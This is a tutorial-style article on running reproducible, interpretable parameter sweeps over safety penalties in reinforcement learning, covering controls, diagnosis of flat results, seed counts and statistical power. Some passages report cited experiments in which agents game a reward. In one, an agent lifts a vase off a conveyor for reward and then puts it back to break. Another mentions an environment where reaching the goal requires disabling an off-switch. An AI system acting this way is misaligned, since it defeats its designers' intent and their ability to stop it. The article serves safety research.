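# Reproducible and Interpretable Parameter Sweeps in Reinforcement Learning Safety Research

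## What a sweep over a safety parameter is and how it can mislead

A parameter sweep is a series of experiments in which one number takes several values while everything else stays the same. Sweeps are common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Safety researchers use them to find out how a number they set before training, such as the size of a penalty for causing damage, affects how safely the trained program behaves. They train the program from scratch at each value, usually more than once, and compare the results.

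Doubts about the reliability of reinforcement learning experiments became prominent around 2018, when *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam et al., 2018) showed that network size, reward scaling and even the choice of random seeds could substantially change an algorithm's measured performance. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann et al., 2023) later gave a full account of how to design such experiments. Sweeps over safety parameters have the same general problems, along with some specific to them.

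### Reinforcement learning in brief

Suppose a cleaning robot trains in a simulated apartment. Its control program is the agent, and the apartment is the environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment (where the robot and the dirt are), takes an action, and receives a reward, a number such as +1 for each patch of dirt it removes. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions. Textbooks such as Bista's *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use s for a state, a for an action, r for a reward and π for the policy, so π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s.

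An episode is one attempt from start to finish, here one cleaning session. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Patterson and colleagues use a maze in which the only reward is 1 at the goal and γ is 0.99. An agent that reaches the goal in about 16 steps earns a return of roughly 0.85, and one that takes 200 steps earns about 0.13. Training adjusts the policy, typically the weights of a neural network, to raise the expected return. A run is one complete training of one system, from start to final policy.

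Researchers usually measure safety with a second number, the cost. The robot might incur a cost of 1 for every vase it knocks over. Researchers can subtract the weighted cost from the reward, so that the agent learns from r − λc, where c is the cost and λ is the penalty weight. Or they can limit the cost and look for the policy with the highest return among those that satisfy J(π) ≤ d, where J(π) is the expected total cost of an episode and d is the most the researchers will accept.

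Both λ and d are safety parameters, which are numbers set in training to change how safely the system behaves. A setting is one combination of parameter values, such as λ = 5 with a learning rate of 0.001 (the learning rate controls how far each update moves the policy). A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator and so determines its random choices. With seed 7, the first episode might begin with dirt under the sofa, and a second run with seed 7 should begin the same way. A sweep is a set of runs in which one or more parameters take a planned series of values, such as λ = 0, 1, 5 and 20 with ten seeds at each. That makes 40 runs, and the total grows quickly because N runs at each of H settings make N × H runs.

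### Controlled experiments and their checks

A sweep is a controlled experiment in which the researcher changes one thing, holds the rest fixed, and compares the result with a control. Someone who feeds rats a sweetener mixed into a liquid also needs rats that drink the liquid alone. Otherwise, if the rats fall ill, either ingredient could be the cause.

Holding the rest fixed requires more than using the same seed. Patterson and colleagues describe two agents that both start from seed 0 but have neural networks of different sizes. The larger network uses more random numbers to set its starting weights. If the agent and environment share one random number generator, the environment then draws a different starting position for each agent, and the two receive quite different data. Using separate generators for the agent and environment removes this difference, so the researcher needs fewer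 runs to detect a real effect.

A learning rate tuned at λ = 0 may not suit λ = 20, so a drop in cleaning performance at the higher penalty may partly reflect a poor learning rate.

A manipulation check is evidence that changing the parameter changed the training as intended. The term comes from psychology. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) traces the idea to an early article by Festinger, who warned researchers against assuming that their manipulations had worked. One of the paper's examples is Schachter's research on whether anxious people seek company. Schachter had a stern man in a white coat announce electric shocks, then asked participants how anxious they felt. In some follow-up experiments, the announcement failed to raise anxiety overall, and comparing the groups showed no effect. When Schachter regrouped participants by the anxiety they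 reported, he found a relationship between anxiety and seeking company. This is only a correlation, but it shows that the original null result could not settle whether anxious people seek company.

For the robot, a manipulation check could be a log of the total penalty the training code subtracted in each run. If the robot breaks vases during training and the log shows no penalty at λ = 20, the value never reached the code. Hauser and colleagues warn that asking people about their feelings can change those feelings. Logging avoids that problem as long as the logging code draws no random numbers from the generator that training uses.

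It is also worth checking that the manipulation changed nothing else. *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* makes this point about experiments that induce anxiety, where a video could also change other states. In reinforcement learning, a larger penalty weight also increases the magnitude of the rewards the agent learns from. Henderson and colleagues found that reward scale alone could determine whether an agent learned, so a penalty sweep may reflect an effect of scale that has little to do with safety.

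A positive control is a run or test in which the effect is known to occur, used to check that the set-up can detect it. *Beyond the null* (Schweinfurth and Frommen, 2024) recommends positive controls for studies of animal behaviour, where false negatives have a long history. For years researchers concluded that chimpanzees cannot tell what others know, because the animals failed tests based on cooperation. A test based on competition then revealed the ability. For the robot, a simple positive control is a scripted policy that drives straight into a vase. If the damage counter stays at zero, the counter is faulty.

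A negative control is a run identical to the others except that the supposed cause is absent, which here means setting λ = 0. If the robot also breaks nothing at λ = 0, the lack of breakage at λ = 20 is no evidence that the penalty works. These checks matter most for a null result, meaning a sweep or comparison that shows no effect from changing the parameter.

### Three meanings of reproducibility

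Researchers define "reproducibility" in several conflicting ways, so plain descriptions are safer than the word itself. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) lists Drummond's definition: "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them." The Association for Computing Machinery swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" in 2020, as *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) discusses.

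| Kind of reproducibility | What the repeat keeps | What the repeat changes | Practices that serve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition: the same numbers | Code, seed, software, hardware | Nothing | Recording runs |
| Agreement across seeds: the same conclusion | Code and settings | Seeds | Choosing the number of seeds, measuring noise |
| Agreement across implementations: the same conclusion | The question and the described method | Code, and often tuning | Choosing the parameter's range, matching baselines, checking training length, using controls, diagnosing flat results |

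In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained a simulated drone to hover. Five runs with the same seed produced identical checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Five runs with different seeds had no checkpoint in common, and their final returns had a standard deviation of about 7% of the mean. Repeating a run exactly therefore does not show how typical it is. Exact repetition is mainly useful for finding faults. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) argue in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers who can replay a doubtful result exactly can investigate it, whether or not it is true.

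Some simulators make exact repetition impossible. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tests agents in several simulated environments, and in one of them, Bullet, user-supplied seeds do not reproduce the starting states of the test episodes. The paper recommends trying to reproduce the averages over seeds and their intervals, not individual training trajectories.

Agreement across implementations is the hardest to get. Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, note that rerunning the same code on the same data is more likely to give the same numbers but can also repeat the same mistake, whereas rebuilding the experiment gives more confidence that a finding is general. Patterson and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to reproduce a well-known comparison between two algorithms, SAC and DDPG, on a simulated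 running task. Following the published description, they got a lower average for SAC than the original paper reported. Examples in the accompanying code included a step that the paper had left out, 10,000 random actions at the start of training, and adding it restored the average. When they also tuned DDPG properly, it was competitive with SAC, and probably better when neither algorithm had the random phase. More seeds on the original configuration would not have uncovered this. The table therefore places baselines, parameter range, training length and controls in the last row, since a conclusion that rests on a badly tuned comparison or a faulty counter is likely to fail when somebody else builds the experiment.

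### Where the variation comes from

Nagarajan and colleagues measured several sources of variation separately. They trained an agent on the Atari game Breakout with all randomness controlled, and five runs matched exactly. Then they let one source vary at a time, with five runs for each. The percentages below are the standard deviation of the final scores divided by their mean.

- Initial weights: the neural network starts from random numbers (44%).
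- Environment: chance events alter what happens, here a one-in-four chance that the game repeats the previous action (38%).
- Action sampling: the agent takes some actions at random in order to explore (17%).
- Data order: training draws past experience in random batches (7%).
- Hardware arithmetic: graphics processors can produce slightly different rounding errors each time (12%).
- Tuning choices: researchers pick different values for everything that the sweep holds fixed (not part of this experiment).

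The order of these percentages deserves little weight. Five runs give only a rough estimate of spread, and the environment group played a modified game with much lower scores. When the comparison used each run's best checkpoint instead of its last, the figure for data order rose to 21%, largely because of one unusually good run. The experiment does show that any one of the five sources is enough to make runs diverge. A small early difference leads the agent to a different action, which gives it different experience to learn from, which changes the policy further. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the cascading effect, and it explains how rounding errors alone can make runs with the same seed diverge.

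Tuning adds bias as well as noise. Suppose a researcher tries 100 equally good settings and reports the best average. That average will almost certainly be too high, because it comes from the setting with the luckiest runs. Similarly, the lowest observed cost in a safety sweep will be too low. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends tuning on several seeds and then testing on separate ones, which removes the lucky seeds from the final estimate.

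### Why safety sweeps are harder to read than performance sweeps

The outcome of interest is often rare. If a policy causes an accident in one episode out of 1,000, a test of 50 independent episodes will show no accident about 95% of the time. Sometimes a whole run fails, and this can be rare too. Patterson and colleagues report that about 5% of runs of DQN, a standard algorithm, performed very poorly on a small navigation task. A set of ten runs will include no such failure about 60% of the time. Researchers who compare performance sometimes discard the highest and lowest quarters of their runs to get a steadier average, but in a safety sweep this could remove the runs that contain the failures.

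Averages can also hide harm within a run. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety by the limit on expected cost given above, and makes clear that this limit does not bound the cost of each episode. A policy with a cost of 0 in 99 episodes and 100 in the next has an average cost of 1, the same as a policy with a cost of 1 in every episode.

People investigate a return of zero in a performance sweep because it looks like a bug, but they accept a violation count of zero because it looks like success. That count can also come from a penalty that never reached the code, a broken counter, too few test episodes, or a robot that has not yet learned to reach the room with the vases. Similarly, *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* warns that a nonsignificant difference may only mean that the data were too insensitive, and recommends reporting whether the confidence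 interval still includes effects large enough to matter.

Finally, a safety sweep has two outcomes, task performance and harm, and a system can do well on one by giving up on the other. For example, a robot that never leaves its charging dock breaks no vases but also does none of its work. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a method called VICRL cut the cost on one task by 88% compared with an agent trained without constraints, but its reward collapsed to −14.12 and it failed to solve the task. On another task, two methods cut the cost by 91% but kept only 14% and 20% of the unconstrained agent's reward. A plot of cost alone would show all of these results as large improvements. Patterson and colleagues advise comparing every algorithm with a very simple one, such as a random policy. For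 a safety sweep, the obvious choice is a policy that does nothing, with its return and cost plotted next to those of every setting.

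## A penalty sweep small enough to work out by hand

This example is constructed, and its numbers come from arithmetic rather than from training an agent. The robot now has to carry a box across a room, and two vases stand on the shortest path. It has three options.

| Option | Return | Side-effect cost | Return minus λ × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, through the vases | 10 | 2 | 10 − 2λ |
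| Detour around them | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot is trained to choose the option with the highest value in the last column. The short route and the detour tie when 10 − 2λ = 9, which gives λ = 0.5. The robot breaks two vases when λ is below 0.5 and none when it is above. Any two options tie when λ equals their difference in return divided by their difference in cost, here (10 − 9) / (2 − 0). A correct sweep shows a sudden step at 0.5 and is flat everywhere else.

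Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, did a similar calculation for a robot carrying a box past one vase. One of the penalties they analysed is b for moving the box and v for breaking the vase, and the extra movement needed to go around the vase reduces the reward by m. With λ as the penalty weight, the robot goes around when λ(v − b/2) > m. The b/2 appears because the detour takes one more step, during which the half-moved box incurs half the penalty. If v is smaller than b/2, no value of λ produces the detour. λ also has an upper limit, because moving the box is penalised on either path and the robot does better by doing nothing when λ is high enough.

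### Three causes of the same flat line

Suppose a researcher tries λ = 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. Even at 0.3 the short route is worth 9.4, more than the detour's 9, so every run ends with a return of 10 and a cost of 2. Nothing is broken, but all four values are below the switch point.

The saved values of the weighted penalty and the return gap between the routes show this. At λ = 0.3, the weighted penalty is 0.6, or 6% of the return, while taking the detour lowers the return by 1, or 10%. The short route's advantage after the penalty is 0.98, 0.94, 0.8 and 0.4 at the four settings. It falls linearly with λ and would reach zero at λ = 0.5, so the next run should use a value near there.

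A value of λ that works in one system is a poor guide to the value another needs. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which introduced a side-effect penalty called attainable utility preservation, proved that multiplying the reward by some factor requires multiplying λ by the same factor. If the robot's returns were 1,000 and 900, the switch point would be 50. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) needed a larger penalty weight to get similar results when the cost for falling into a hole was lower. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) adjusts for the scale of the penalty by dividing λ by the range of each variable that the agent should leave alone, but it still uses λ = 10 for two algorithms and 2 for a third.

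Now suppose the range is the same but the penalty code has a bug. The code should compare the room's current state with its starting state, but the programmer stored a reference to the current state instead of a copy of the starting state. The code therefore compares the current state with itself, and the training penalty is zero at every λ. The separate test code counts broken vases correctly, so it reports a return of 10 and a cost of 2 at every λ.

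These are exactly the scores from the sweep that stopped too low, so the final scores can't be used to tell the two causes apart, and more seeds would only repeat the same numbers. The raw penalty, before the code multiplies it by λ, does distinguish them. On the short route, it is 2 when the code works and 0 when it has the bug. The weighted penalty is less reliable because at λ = 0.01 it is 0.02, which appears as 0.0 in a log rounded to one decimal place. A raw penalty of 0 indicates a bug only in episodes where vases broke, because a robot that has learned the detour also incurs no penalty.

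Language-model training has a subtler relative of this bug. Researchers often add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from a reference model, with a weight written β. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, describe open-source projects whose code estimates the penalty correctly but differentiates it in the wrong way. The simplest estimate for a sampled answer y is log π(y) − log π_ref(y). The reference model does not depend on the weights in training, so differentiating leaves only ∇log π(y). Averaged over the model's own answers, this is

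Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

With this estimate, the penalty adds noise to training but doesn't pull the model towards the reference model at any value of β. A log of the raw penalty would still look normal, so it is better to check whether the measured distance from the reference model falls as β rises. Tang and Munos saw this distance grow in a small test where the only aim was to reduce it.

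The resulting sweep may not be flat. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two language models with this faulty penalty at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. In theory, every setting should have behaved like β = 0, but one model became unstable at 0.1 and 1, and the other at 0.05, 0.3 and 1. Someone who saw only the scores could easily mistake these differences for an effect of staying close to the reference model.

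The third cause is that the robot never tries the detour. Suppose the code is correct and the sweep uses higher values, λ = 0.6, 1, 2 and 4. The penalty now outweighs the return gap, but the robot has only tried the short route and standing still. The short route is worth 8.8, 8, 6 and 2 at these settings, always more than the 0 for standing still, so the robot keeps taking it and the cost stays at 2. The raw and weighted penalties both look right. The visit count, the number of training episodes in which the robot took the detour, reveals the cause because it is zero. Turner and colleagues guarded against this by having their agent act at random for the first 4,000 of its 6,000 training episodes.

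### A false success at λ = 10

For a robot that has not found the detour, the second switch point is λ = 5, where the value of the short route, 10 − 2λ, reaches zero. At λ = 10 that value is −10, so the robot stands still and records a cost of 0, like the cleaning robot that never left its dock. Task completion distinguishes the two behaviors, since a robot that stands still completes 0% of its tasks and one that takes the detour completes 100%.

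| Constructed case | λ | Return | Evaluated cost | Raw penalty in training | Detour episodes | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep works | 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 at first, then 0 | Many | 100% |
| Range too low | 0.3 | 10 | 2 | 2 | Some | 100% |
| Comparison bug | 0.3 | 10 | 2 | 0 | Some | 100% |
| Detour never tried | 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 | None | 100% |
| Standing still | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 at first, then 0 | None | 0% |

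If half the runs at λ = 10 find the detour and half stand still, the average return is 4.5, which no run achieved. This is a reason to plot runs individually, as Patterson and colleagues advise.

Published sweeps show the same pattern. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) trained agents in a grid world where patterns grow and decay on their own, and penalized them by λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. In one task, the agent had to remove unwanted patterns from a board that also held random generators of new ones. As λ rose from 0 to 0.5, 1 and 1.5, side effects on fragile patterns fell from 0.28 to 0.23, 0.10 and 0.01, on a scale where 1 is the maximum possible. Task performance fell from 0.76 to 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. In a navigation task, a penalty of λ = 0.1 cut the share of completed levels from 64% to 6.7% without reducing side effects, which went from 0.62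 to 0.65.

For attainable utility preservation, it is possible to work out where inaction starts. The agent receives

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

The penalty adds up how much an action changes the return the agent could still get on each of a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. It is divided by a scale, which is the total return available on those goals if the agent does nothing, and then multiplied by λ. Reaching the main goal ends the episode, so the return available on the other goals drops to zero and the penalty equals the scale. The agent therefore gains 1 for the main goal and loses λ, which leaves 1 − λ. This is negative when λ is above 1, so the agent never reaches the goal, as Turner and colleagues observed. At small values of λ, side effects returned in a task where the agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner.

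Their plots count four outcomes separately, according to whether the agent completed the task and whether it caused a side effect. This is better than a single score, though an incomplete task is not always a failure. In one of their environments, the agent can reach the goal only by disabling its off-switch, so the best outcome is to leave the task undone.

Raising the penalty gradually can help keep the robot from standing still. Wainwright and Eckersley did this, and *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) linearly increases a penalty on jerky movement so that the policy has more freedom early on to discover high-return behaviour. In the constructed example, a penalty that rises linearly from 0 to 10 is between 0.5 and 5 for 45% of the increase. In that range the detour is already the best option, and a robot that has not found it still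 has a reason to leave the start. The robot is therefore more likely to find the detour, but this is not guaranteed, and the SafeLife agents became inactive despite the gradual increase.

Krakovna and colleagues wanted an automatic way to keep λ below the level at which the agent stops doing its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but adjusts λ while the system operates, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Because λ changes over time, the log has to record its value throughout.

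### Diagnosing a null result in order

The checks below are ordered from least to most effort. The order also matters for interpretation, because a policy's failure to change with λ is uninformative if λ never reached the objective.

1. Did the parameter enter the objective? Run a scripted policy along the short route through the training code at two values of λ. The objective should be 10 at λ = 0 and 8 at λ = 1. This takes two episodes and no training, and it catches the comparison bug. For a penalty inside the loss function, also check that its average gradient is not zero.

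2. Was the term large enough to matter? Compare the return that the safer behaviour gives up with the weighted penalty that it saves. A large penalty has no influence if it is equally large for both. Krakovna and colleagues found this in a grid world where the shortest path pushes a box into a corner and a slightly longer one leaves it recoverable. The longer path gives up only 2 points of reward out of 45. One of the penalties they tested depends on how easily the agent can restore the starting state. After a push in any direction, the agent and the box cannot both get back to where they began, so this penalty reaches its maximum on either path and no weight favours the safer one. Their own penalty, relative reachability, counts the states that the agent has put out of reach, and it produced the safer path at weights from 0.05 to 2.

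3. Did the policy change? Compare what the agents do as well as how they score. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Under one penalty and a low weight, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put it back on the belt to break. At higher weights it never touched the vase. The safety score was 0 both times because the vase broke both times, so a flat score concealed a complete change in behaviour. Learning curves can help too. In the box task, some penalties gave the same unsafe final score at every weight below a threshold, but the agent took longer and longer to reach that score as the weight approached it.

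4. Could the behaviour occur? A scripted detour shows whether the environment permits it, and visit counts show whether the agent ever tried it. Training may also have stopped too soon. Sometimes the reward leaves nothing to trade off. In a version of the conveyor belt with a plate of sushi in place of the vase, the reward is always 0, so every positive weight ranks the policies in the same order. A flat line is then the correct result.

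5. Could the measure detect it? The positive control here is the scripted short route, for which the test code should report a cost of 2. For a scripted policy that stands still it should report 0. In SafeLife, standing still gives a different answer. The measure compares samples of randomly changing patterns, so it reads about 0.1 for those patterns even when the agent leaves them alone. A difference between 0.09 and 0.10 on that measure means nothing.

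6. Were there enough runs? This comes last because extra runs are expensive and cannot repair any of the earlier faults. Wainwright and Eckersley's histograms each show a single trained agent playing 100 levels ten times, so their spread describes differences between levels and attempts. It does not show how much a second training run would differ.

A null result that passes all six checks is evidence about the range the sweep covered. Patterson and colleagues argue that researchers need to test many values across a wide range before claiming that a parameter hardly matters.

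### What to save, and what to drop

Most of these checks rely on per-setting diagnostics, which are measurements kept separately for every setting and seed, beyond the headline score.

| Question | What to save during training | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Did the parameter enter the objective? | λ as the training code used it, raw penalty, total objective | Raw penalty of 0 in an episode with damage |
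| Was the term large enough to matter? | Weighted penalty as a share of return; return and raw penalty for each route | The safer route gives up more return than it saves in penalty |
| Did the policy change? | How often the agent takes each route; action probabilities on a fixed set of states | No difference between settings |
| Could the behaviour occur? | Visit counts over the whole of training, task completion | No visits to the safer route |
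| Could the measure detect it? | Test results for the scripted policies, saved with each version of the test code | No cost on the short route, or some cost for standing still |
| Were there enough runs? | Each run's seed and results, before averaging | Only averages survive |

The storage these need ranges from megabytes to hundreds of gigabytes. In a sweep of 40 runs, each with 20,000 episodes of 50 steps, saving twelve numbers per episode at four bytes each takes about 1 MB per run, or 38 MB in total. Saving an 84 by 84 pixel greyscale image at every step takes about 7 GB per run, or 280 GB in total. Checkpoints of a network with a million weights take 4 MB each, so saving 100 per run takes 16 GB across the sweep. A single checkpoint of a language model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes 14 GB, so keeping only the final one from each of 40 runs takes 560 GB.

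When storage is short, the first things to keep are those that nobody can recompute later. A final checkpoint is enough to measure cost, task completion and action probabilities again, but it does not contain the penalties that the agent incurred during training or the routes that it tried and abandoned. Recovering those would mean repeating the whole training run from its seed, which works only if the run can be reproduced exactly. The episode totals and counters therefore come first, then the final checkpoint of every run. After that, a few intermediate checkpoints are more useful than a dense series from one run.

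Full recordings can be limited to a small sample of episodes. Recording one episode in every thousand takes about 7 MB per run at the image size above. These recordings can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to count, but they cannot replace the counters. If the robot took the detour in only ten of its 20,000 episodes, the sample would include none of those ten about 99% of the time.

The parts of a cost are also worth recording separately, because a total can hide a shift from one kind of harm to another. In Wainwright and Eckersley's removal task with generators, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 reduced damage to fragile patterns from 0.28 to 0.23 but increased disruption of randomly generated patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. The penalty applied to any change from the starting state, including growth the agent had not caused, so the agent had a reason to destroy what the generators produced.

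## How many seeds a comparison needs: twenty seeds on a safety benchmark

The last of the six checks was whether there were enough runs. For a long time researchers settled this by habit. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, note that every deep reinforcement learning paper in one review had used five seeds or fewer. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured the downside of using few seeds in a safety benchmark. CRAX is a collection of simulated robot tasks, each with a reward and a cost, and a policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. The simulation runs on a graphics processor, where 500 million training steps can take as little as 13 minutes, so the team could train eight methods on eight tasks with 20 seeds each, or 1,280 runs.

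### What happened as seeds were added

Tomilin and colleagues calculated the average final score for each method and task, with a 95% confidence interval. They expressed half the interval's width as a percentage of the average, then averaged these percentages over all methods and over both reward and cost. The result was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With three seeds, the intervals of different methods overlapped for most of training, so it was unclear which method was better.

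With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle, where a simple rolling robot moves around an arena. It was about 30% on three harder tasks: pushing a block, walking with some feet off the ground, and stepping between hazards. With 20 seeds, it was still about 30% on the hardest tasks, because runs occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to give similar results, but the next 17 gave different ones. Someone who stopped at three could not have known this from the interval.

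A percentage of the average is a convenient unit, but it can mislead when the quantity is a cost. On the easiest version of the walking task, a method called FOCOPS had an average cost of 1.6. An interval of plus or minus 100% would be only 1.6 units wide on each side, which hardly matters when the limit is 25. On Point Goal the opposite problem arises. FOCOPS earned the highest reward of all eight methods, 37.2, but its cost was 25.1, so it counted as unsafe. The best safe method was PPOLag, with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. If these costs are uncertain by anything like the 5% typical of that task, or about 1.25 units, ten seeds can't establish which of the two is under the limit. (On two other tasks the limit makes no difference, since even a method that ignores cost stays below it.)

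### From the spread of runs to an interval

Suppose n runs at one setting have an average score M and a standard deviation s. Another set of n runs would give a slightly different average. The standard error, s/√n, estimates how much such averages vary, and halving it takes four times as many runs. The 95% confidence interval is

M ± t × s/√n.

The multiplier t would be 1.96 if the true standard deviation, σ, were known. Patterson and colleagues explain that t has to be larger with few runs because s is then a poor estimate of σ. The table gives the half-width in units of the standard deviation. It also gives the smallest true difference between two settings that a standard test would detect 80% of the time.

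| Runs per setting | t | Half-width | Smallest difference with 80% power | Half-width in CRAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 3.1 | 40% of the average |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 2.0 | 22% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 1.3 | 5% to 30%, depending on the task |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 | 0.9 | About 30% on the hardest tasks |

Going from three runs to five halves the interval on any benchmark because t falls and √n rises, and this is roughly what happened in CRAX. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, and they use ten for their main results. But the steep early drop comes mostly from the formula, so it isn't evidence that five seeds are enough. Going from five to 20 should still cut the interval by more than half. On the hardest tasks, going from ten to 20 should have reduced the interval from 30% to about 20%, but it stayed near 30%, probably because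 the later seeds included failed runs, which increased s.

In this calculation, n is the number of training runs, not test episodes. Tomilin and colleagues tested each final policy on 128 episodes, but treating the episodes from three policies as 384 observations would make the interval far too narrow.

The t interval also assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve. The usual alternative, the bootstrap, draws n scores at random from the n observed ones, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this thousands of times and uses the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for most comparisons because it assumes less, but Colas and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs. They took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups from them at random, and tested for a difference between the groups. Since all the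 runs came from the same algorithm, any difference detected was a false positive. With five runs per group, the bootstrap's false positive rate was about 10% instead of the intended 5%, while the rate for a version of the t-test was only slightly above 5%.

Neither method accounts for failures that don't appear in the sample. Patterson and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that fails in about 5% of runs. When none of the ten sampled runs failed, both intervals missed the true average. About 20 runs gave accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 gave an accurate average.

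For safety, the average may be the wrong thing to estimate. Even if none of 20 runs fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, since at that rate all 20 would succeed about 5% of the time. When individual runs matter, Patterson and colleagues suggest a tolerance interval, which is a range that contains a stated share of all runs, say 90%, with a stated confidence. Its width doesn't shrink to zero as runs are added, because the runs differ from one another. The simplest version spans the lowest to highest observed scores and needs 46 runs to cover 90% of runs with 95% confidence.

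### The chance of missing a real difference

Two early experiments made the problem of small samples well known. Henderson and colleagues trained ten agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, with identical settings and different seeds. When they split the agents into two groups of five and plotted each group's average, the curves looked like those of two different algorithms. A t-test averaged over training gave p = 0.0016, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no true difference. Colas and colleagues compared two groups of five runs of the algorithm DDPG on the same task, and the groups differed with p = 0.031 although both used the same code.

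Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those splits will show a large difference by chance. Henderson and colleagues' result therefore shows that such a difference can occur, but not how often. The random regrouping by Colas and colleagues gives a better estimate of the frequency. False positives of this kind occur in roughly 5% to 10% of comparisons with five seeds.

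The opposite error is to miss a difference that exists. The probability of detecting a true difference of a given size is called power. Suppose two values of λ get n runs each, both with standard deviation σ, and the true difference between their averages is δ. The observed difference has a variance of σ²/n + σ²/n, so its standard error is σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed one is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would fall short half the time. To succeed 80% of the time, δ must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero. Therefore

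δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n), which gives n = 2 × 2.8² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16(σ/δ)².

A difference as large as the standard deviation needs about 16 runs per setting, and one half as large needs about 64.

The formula gives too few runs when samples are small, because the critical value of t is then well above 1.96. When δ = 2σ, it gives four runs per setting, but four runs have a power of only about 65%, and it takes six to get above 80%. The error is small when δ = σ, where the formula gives 16 runs and the correct number is 17.

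A bigger difficulty is that σ must be estimated, usually from a small pilot. Colas and colleagues compared two ways of adding exploration noise to DDPG. In a pilot with five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, and the test gave p = 0.1. They calculated a 51% chance of missing a difference of that size with five seeds, and 19% with ten. They then ran each method with ten seeds and got p = 0.0037. Their calculation uses a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. The two-sided formula above gives about 12 runs.

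They also show that the standard deviation from a five-run pilot is slightly too low on average, and can easily be 40% too low. In one of their examples, a researcher relying on a pilot with that error would plan seven runs when the comparison needs 17. They recommend a pilot of 20 runs, which is often as large as the whole experiment. A less demanding precaution is to plan for a standard deviation well above the pilot's.

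The CRAX figures can serve as pilot data. Dividing each half-width by the multiplier in the table gives a standard deviation of about 18% of the average overall, 7% on the two easiest tasks and 42% on the hard ones. Detecting a 10% difference on an easy task takes about nine runs per setting. Detecting a 20% difference takes about 14 runs per setting at the overall spread and about 70 on a hard task. These estimates are rough because the figures mix eight methods and combine reward with cost.

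A sweep involves several comparisons, which increases the chance of a false alarm. Comparing three penalty weights with λ = 0 at a 5% threshold would give a 14% probability of at least one false alarm if the comparisons were independent. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With three comparisons, the 16 in the formula becomes about 21. Patterson and colleagues prefer to ask a narrower question with fewer comparisons.

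### "No effect detected" and "an effect smaller than δ"

A researcher can use an equivalence test to show that an effect is too small to matter, not merely undetected. The researcher sets a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and tests whether the data rule out a difference of δ or larger.

Suppose a researcher compares λ = 5 with λ = 20 for the cleaning robot and decides that a difference of half a vase per session would matter. Runs at each setting have a standard deviation of 0.6 vases, and the observed difference is 0.1. The equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one against a true difference of +0.5 or more and the other against a true difference of −0.5 or less. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the effect is smaller than half a vase. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval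 for the difference lies entirely between −0.5 and +0.5. The level is 90% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

With five runs per setting, that interval goes from about −0.6 to 0.8. The researcher has detected no effect, but a difference large enough to matter is still possible. With 20 runs per setting and the same observed difference, the interval goes from about −0.2 to 0.4, and the researcher can say that the effect is smaller than half a vase. A very large experiment might give an interval from 0.05 to 0.15, in which case the effect would be real but too small to matter.

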